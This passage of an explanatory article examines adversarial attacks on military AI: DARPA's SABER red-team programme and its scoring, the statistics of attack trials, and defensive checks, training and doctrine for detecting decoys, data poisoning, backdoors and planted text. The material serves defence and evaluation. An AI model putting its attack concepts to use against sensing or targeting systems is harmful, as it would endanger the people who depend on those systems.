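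A test of the model's accuracy on altered images would leave out most of this. Suppose the model misreads 90 percent of stored pictures that contain the pattern. In the field, the team gets the sheet into place in time on 50 percent of runs. When it does, the cameras see the pattern clearly 60 percent of the time, the model then misreads it 90 percent of the time, and the driving software responds to that error by slowing down half the time. The attack therefore delays the vehicle on

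0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 13.5 percent of runs.

An accuracy test can also understate the effect of an attack. If the attack causes errors in 100 of the 10,000 frames the vehicle records on a journey, accuracy falls by one percentage point. But if all 100 frames come at the entrance to a narrow bridge and the vehicle stops there, the supplies do not arrive.

### What DARPA counts as success

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week. The first sets a baseline with existing methods. The red team's score should then exceed that baseline by 10 percent in the third month, 20 percent in the sixth and 40 percent in the ninth. DARPA calls the score AI red team effectiveness (ARTE) and calculates it as

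ARTE = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The θs are weights that sum to 1 and reflect how much each item matters in the exercise. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack makes the denominator smaller and so raises the score.

In the supply vehicle example, P is 16 / 20 = 0.8. If T is 0.6, C is 0.5 and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the bottom of the fraction is 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.70, and the score is 1.43. To reach the final target, the team has to raise the score to 2.0, and there are very different ways to do it:

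| | P | T | C | Vehicle's speed under attack | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 16 km/h | 1.43 |
| More damaging attack | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 9.3 km/h | 2.0 |
| Faster and cheaper attack | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 16 km/h | 2.0 |

The second attack would worry a crew waiting for supplies. The third does no more harm to a single journey than the baseline, but an enemy could repeat it much more often. Combining damage, time and cost makes sense for comparing methods, but anyone who relies on the vehicle needs the three figures separately.

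The targets also measure how much the red team improves, not how safe the vehicle is. Doubling the effect of a very weak attack may still leave the vehicle usable, and a team that starts with a very effective attack could miss its 40 percent target because it has little room to improve.

The table in Bastian's briefing confusingly defines P for the drone as the mission failure rate divided by the mission success rate, which would make a successful attack lower the red team's score. If a drone normally succeeds in 80 percent of missions and an attack cuts that to 20 percent, this version of P is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, the worst possible value for the red team on the solicitation's scale. The solicitation divides performance with the attack by performance without it, which gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and rewards the attack as intended.

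### Contracts, but no public results

DARPA planned to start SABER in early November 2025, but the first contracts date from 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs until 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which records 51 bids. BAE Systems received $3,888,370, according to the award notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million to develop attacks that work in the physical world. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

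DARPA told bidders that it is not interested in defence under SABER, although some of the publicity suggests that the programme will protect military AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes the work as defence in its headline, and Kitware also mentions techniques to protect against attacks. The results may help other people build protection, but a SABER contract does not mean that a protected vehicle will follow.

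Counted from February 2026, the solicitation's schedule puts the ground-vehicle exercise between June 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. On that schedule, the red team would have done its baseline experiment in June 2026 and its first experiment with new tools in August. No public source confirms that either experiment took place, and no results appear to be public as of early October 2026.

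The results may never be fully public, because participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The lack of published results therefore doesn't show whether the attacks succeeded. For now, nobody outside the programme can cite SABER as evidence that a fielded system is secure or vulnerable, and a supplier's participation doesn't show how well its product performed.

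Even complete results would come from only two systems, a vehicle and a drone. Bastian argues that these differ enough in viewpoint, sensors and movement for the red team's methods to carry over to new systems. The methods may carry over, but their success rates will depend on each system's software and surroundings, so a rate measured on a forest track would be a poor estimate for Maven's overhead detectors.

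### What 20 failed attacks can prove

Suppose DARPA did publish a good result, in which the red team tried one attack 20 times and it failed every time. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Despite the perfect test record, the attack could therefore succeed about 14 percent of the time. At that rate, an army that sent 100 vehicles against an enemy using it would expect to lose or delay about 14 of them.

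More trials lower the limit slowly. The red team would need 59 failures in a row to bring it below 5 percent and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. At ten runs a day, 299 runs would take 30 days, longer than an entire exercise of four one-week experiments. The team would have to spend that time repeating one attack instead of looking for better ones.

The trials may not be independent either. If the red team does five runs a day for four days and flat light ruins the pattern on all four, the 20 failures are little evidence of how the pattern would perform on a sunny day. In the extreme case, where every run on the same day must have the same outcome, there are effectively only four trials, and the upper limit rises to 53 percent. Spreading the runs over different days, places and seasons would help more than adding runs on the same afternoon.

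If an attack with a printed sheet fails 20 times, the result puts an upper limit only on how often that sheet would work against the version of the software that the team tested. The team cannot infer from this how often a poisoned database would work, or a better sheet that the enemy designs next year. If the defenders retrain the model a month later, the old attack might begin to work, and the 20 failures would not be a test of the retrained model.

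## What commanders and operators can check, and how they are trained

A commander who receives an AI system will seldom have the kind of attack-test results that DARPA hopes to get from SABER, but the commander's staff can still check a good deal. The sequence of checks below draws on research into attacks, guidance on data security, and military rules, and no single published document contains all of it. Most of the checks also catch ordinary faults, which is useful because staff rarely know at the start whether a fault or an enemy caused the problem.

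### Before use: tests, access and a fallback

An accuracy figure is useful only if the test conditions resembled those in which the system will operate. Unfamiliar terrain is one risk, and poor image quality is another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a model trained on sharp images may do badly when only blurred ones are available in combat. Staff should therefore ask about the season, terrain and sensors in the test, which software version was tested, and whether anyone tried to fool the system. For the launcher detector, they should ask whether the test area contained decoys. Defense One recommends structured red-teaming and rigorous evaluation over one-off demonstrations.

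No unit can test against every attack. To set priorities, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether the enemy wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do, what that would cost it, and what a countermeasure would cost the defender. An enemy with missile launchers has a strong reason to protect them, and decoys are cheap, so testing against decoys should be a high priority. Testing against a computed patch meant to hide a moving launcher from a satellite should be a much lower priority, because the enemy would struggle to make the patch work.

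Staff also need to know who can alter the system's data. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued joint guidance on AI data security with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and drift, in which incoming data gradually stops resembling the training data. It recommends records of where data came from, cryptographic fingerprints, digital signatures and access controls. A unit can ask who labelled the training images, who may approve a change to the model, and who may add documents to the collection a chatbot reads, even though it cannot inspect millions of images itself. If nobody can answer, the commander has a reason to limit what the system may do.

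The last check before use is whether the unit can work without the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by the software may cut the people and time available for decisions, leaving the force less able to cope when the software fails. If, as their figure for Maven suggests, 20 people with the software do the work of 2,000, the same 20 might do only 1 percent of that work without it. The real drop would probably be smaller, since they would have better communications than a staff had in 2003, but the unit should decide in advance which tasks come first. The 20 would also need to practice working without the software, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves.

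### During use: independent evidence and recent changes

Some outputs are much easier to check than others. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College Press monograph, points out that an operator can check a classifier's report of a tank against the sensor data. When a language model recommends a plan, nobody can compare it with the right answer. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was sound, since a bad plan can succeed by luck and a sound one can fail. Staff can still check the facts that a plan depends on, such as the location of the enemy's launchers.

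In Pfaff's example, software flags an odd formation of armoured vehicles, and soldiers suspect either a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defences. They search for radio signals, supply vehicles and communications that would fit each explanation. Analysts can treat a launcher alert the same way. A working launcher needs a crew, fuel and a means of receiving orders. A disciplined crew will hide signs of these, so finding none proves little, but a fuel truck beside one of the 86 alerts is a reason to look there first.

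Another sensor can do some of this sorting automatically. In the launcher example with 60 decoys, the camera's detector produced 85.6 alerts, of which 18, or 21 percent, were real. Suppose a radar then examines each alert and passes 90 percent of the real launchers and 10 percent of all the false alerts:

- real launchers: 18 × 0.9 = 16.2
- false alerts: 67.6 × 0.1 = 6.8

The share of alerts that are real rises to 16.2 of 23.0, or 71 percent. At two minutes an alert, the review takes 46 minutes instead of nearly three hours. The radar also rejects 1.8 real launchers, so analysts would do better to move the alerts it rejects to the end of the list than to delete them.

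The improvement depends on the radar rejecting decoys that have already fooled the camera. If the enemy adds metal that imitates a launcher's radar echo, the radar might accept 80 percent of the flagged decoys while still rejecting 90 percent of the ordinary objects. The last column below shows the effect of adding a third sensor with exactly the same weaknesses as the fooled radar.

| | Camera alone | Plus a radar that rejects decoys | Plus a radar fooled by decoys | Plus two sensors fooled by decoys |
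|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 18 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary objects | 19.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Decoys | 48 | 4.8 | 38.4 | 30.7 |
| Total alerts | 85.6 | 23.0 | 56.6 | 45.5 |
| Share that are real | 21% | 71% | 29% | 32% |

Three sensors that the same decoys can fool do far worse than two with different weaknesses, and they miss more real launchers. Before counting a sensor as confirmation, staff should therefore ask what the enemy would have to do to fool it as well. Similarly, two written intelligence reports based on the same intercepted message are one source, however many headquarters have repeated it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that users will skip such checks because they believe the software "already cross-checks everything".

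Operators should also ask what changed before an odd result. Suppose the number of alerts jumps from 38 to 86 overnight. The enemy may have put out decoys or moved in real launchers, but a technician may also have installed a new version of the detector. Running the previous day's images through the new version helps operators tell which happened. If the old images now produce about 86 alerts, the update is the likely cause. If they still produce 38, the scene or the sensor has changed.

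This comparison requires saved images and a record of each software version. Under Pentagon rules that took effect in September, developers who use AI to generate or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk. The rules do not guarantee that an operator can find out what changed in a targeting model after a recent update.

### After suspicion: preserve, report, restrict and restore

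Staff who suspect manipulation should save the evidence before anyone restarts or updates the system. They need the original images or documents, the software version, the output, and a note of what people did with it. A screenshot of the output is not enough because it omits the input that caused it. The readable logs that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want are useful only if the repair doesn't erase them. The saved material can also speed up the repair because, as Zhang and colleagues note, an enemy who uses decoys gives the defender examples to retrain on immediately.

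The unit should then report the problem, even if it has seen only one case. Ten headquarters might each find one dummy launcher with the same missing axle, and only someone who receives all ten reports could see the pattern. Zhang and colleagues recommend support staff who watch for patterns of failure and can quickly tell when a system is under attack.

Meanwhile, the commander can restrict the system or withdraw it. The launcher detector, for example, might be allowed to keep searching, with no strike permitted until another kind of sensor confirms the target. Withdrawal makes more sense when staff can't tell which outputs the attack has affected, as with a suspected backdoor. The Department of Defense's policy *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires interfaces that show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Software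 that only recommends targets falls outside that policy, but its users need the same controls.

After a system is patched, testers should run it on both the saved attack material and ordinary images, since a detector that rejects every dummy may also have begun to reject real launchers. If an intruder altered the data, the defender must restore a copy from before the intrusion. The fingerprints recommended in the 2025 guidance can help identify such a copy if someone made them before the attack.

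### How quickly a force can respond

Zhang and colleagues compare AI under attack with radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices. Drawing on Alfred Price's history of that contest, they argue that it mattered how quickly each side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it from the battlefield, and issued a replacement. The table shows their estimates for AI alongside an invented case in which an enemy introduces a new type of decoy.

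| Task | RAND's estimate | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable | 10 days |
| Devise a fix or new tactics | Days to weeks | 7 days |
| Distribute software | Hours | 6 hours |
| Retrain personnel | Weeks | 3 weeks |

RAND's estimates are rough judgements, not the results of a timed exercise. In the invented case, the repaired detector reaches the force after a little over 17 days. If retraining starts once the fix is ready, staff finish it after 38 days. Distributing the software instantly would save six hours, while noticing the attack twice as fast would save five days. From day 10, the commander can also limit the damage by restricting the detector, without waiting for a fix.

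An attack on military AI can be harder to notice than the wartime radar jamming it is compared to. In July 1943, British bombers dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes, and the operators could see at once that something was wrong. But a pattern that hides a launcher from an AI system leaves the screen looking normal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the defender is at a disadvantage against attacks that cause false negatives, where the system misses a real target.

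Spot checks by eye can give earlier warning that a detector is missing targets. Suppose the enemy has hidden five launchers among 1,000 map squares where the detector found nothing. An analyst who examines 50 randomly chosen squares a day, and recognises any launcher in them, has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent chance of finding at least one each day, so the average wait is about four and a half days. Checking 100 squares a day raises the chance to 41 percent and cuts the wait to about two and a half days. A commander can therefore get faster warning by assigning more analyst time, though a mobile launcher may have fired by then.

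Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that an attack will work only once if the defender discovers it. This is plausible for a pattern the size of a football field, because an enemy is unlikely to repaint it every few days. Dummies are easier to change, and the enemy may have several designs in storage, so a detector retrained to recognise one design may still miss another.

### What armed forces require and teach

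American policy has recognised for more than a decade that enemy deception can cause weapons to fail. The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 version still required commanders and operators to use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and safety rules.

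On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no finished version appears to be public as of October.

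Congress may act on the directive's main gap. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A proposal in Congress would also require some governance of decision-support systems, such as those that helped plan strikes on Iran, a Hudson Institute analyst explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

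A separate 2021 memo sets out six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects on 14 October. Six of the ten officials it surveyed had identified risks in operational use. Four reported that their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, a force has little chance of noticing an attack designed to stay hidden. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to establish a rate for the more than 300 under way.

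A more basic problem is that training is short of staff. The Pentagon division that helps manage education on the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. KJZZ also reports that the department is unlikely to fill the rest.

Under the governability principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, users should be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. The strategy also calls on members to protect AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. It leaves most of the practical work to national forces, so practice with manipulated outputs may be part of training in some members' armies and absent in others.

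Britain has more detailed internal rules. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across defence, not only to weapons. It builds on principles from 2022 that require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and the systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. These requirements fit the checks above well, but they do not by themselves show how many hours operators spend learning to recognise an attack, or how well they do afterwards.

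The most concrete descriptions of such exercises are in Chinese sources. *PLA Daily* proposes adding deception to simulations and running war games in which operators practise spotting and overriding bad advice from a machine, according to Defense One. Later commentary suggests that instructors observe when officers override a wrong algorithm and ask them to explain why. Recent guidance also covers how units collect, label and track data, and those rules feed into training scenarios, reviews after exercises and performance scores. The war games are mostly newspaper proposals, so they don't show how many Chinese officers have taken part. The 2023 drill in which drone pilots sorted real targets from fakes is firmer evidence, but it trained them to recognise decoys rather than overrule software.

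Defense One recommends similar exercises for American units, against opponents equipped with AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend training commanders and technical staff. Commanders need to know why an AI system's confident recommendation may be wrong, and technicians need to know what evidence to save before they fix the system.

### Whether training works, and how it can go wrong

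Little public evidence shows how well any of this training works against manipulated military AI. The most relevant experiments are older and studied automation that failed without being attacked. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. If the same holds for soldiers, a course would do more to stop them from striking a dummy the AI flags as a target than to help them find a hidden launcher it misses, and adding a second analyst at the same screen would not help.

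Showing people real failures may work better than warning them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran an experiment with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The sample was small, and the participants had information they could use to check the aid, which a commander who sees only a finished report lacks. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than young civilians, but that study adds little evidence here because it did not test a course of training.

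A badly designed drill can teach people to overrule good advice. Suppose an exercise makes the software wrong half the time, and trainees learn to overrule 80 percent of its wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones. With two possible answers, they finish the exercise with 80 percent correct, against 50 percent for someone who always obeyed the software. In the field, the software is right 95 percent of the time. The same habits now produce

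0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 80 percent

correct answers, 15 points worse than obeying it. An instructor who scored only how often trainees caught a bad recommendation would give them high marks.

Exercises therefore need long stretches in which the software is right, and scoring should count the times trainees wrongly reject good advice. It also helps to give trainees something specific to check, such as whether the radar found metal where the software reported a launcher. Trainees who overrule an alert on that basis can keep using the check when the software's error rate changes, unlike those who have learned only that it "gets it wrong a lot".

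Too much distrust can also help the enemy. One purpose of decoys and poisoned data is to make the defender abandon a useful system and return to slower manual work. If a single publicised deception persuades every unit to switch off its detectors, the enemy gains far more than it did from the deception itself. This is a good reason to restrict a system only in the situation where it failed, if staff can identify that situation.

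### Fast adoption or slower fielding

The Pentagon argues in its AI strategy of 9 January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It plans to give the forces the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated the argument on 30 September when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. He complained that the Pentagon's procedures cannot keep up with changes in warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

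There are good reasons to field military AI quickly. The US military currently takes 72 hours to plan a day of air missions, including 12 to 18 hours to assign aircraft to targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that AI could cut the assignment step to a few hours and let planners add a target after the list has closed. Waiting for perfect software prolongs existing delays and human errors. Early use also improves the software. The XVIII Airborne Corps' first experiment with Maven in 2020 did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to its targeting. RAND's response times also support fast updates, since a force that needs a year to approve a patch must wait that long to use a fix written in a week.

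In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The strategy memo gives some grounds for his concern, because it orders monthly measurement of deployment speed but its unclassified text does not require testing systems against manipulation.

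Learning through use also protects less against an enemy than against ordinary errors. Operators notice and report many ordinary errors, so the software improves. But they are much less likely to notice a backdoor that the enemy is saving for a war, or a launcher that never appeared on the screen.

Thirty days may be enough for some tests. Testers can send thousands of documents containing planted text to a new language model in a day. Testing a detector on a vehicle takes much longer, because people have to set up each run outdoors in different light and weather. Changing the model also means repeating the tests of whatever it connects to, since a chatbot that resisted planted text when it could only write summaries may cause harm once it can alter a target list. A commander could adopt a new model within the thirty days for drafting documents that staff will check anyway, and keep the older,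 tested version for targeting until testers have tried the same attacks on its replacement.
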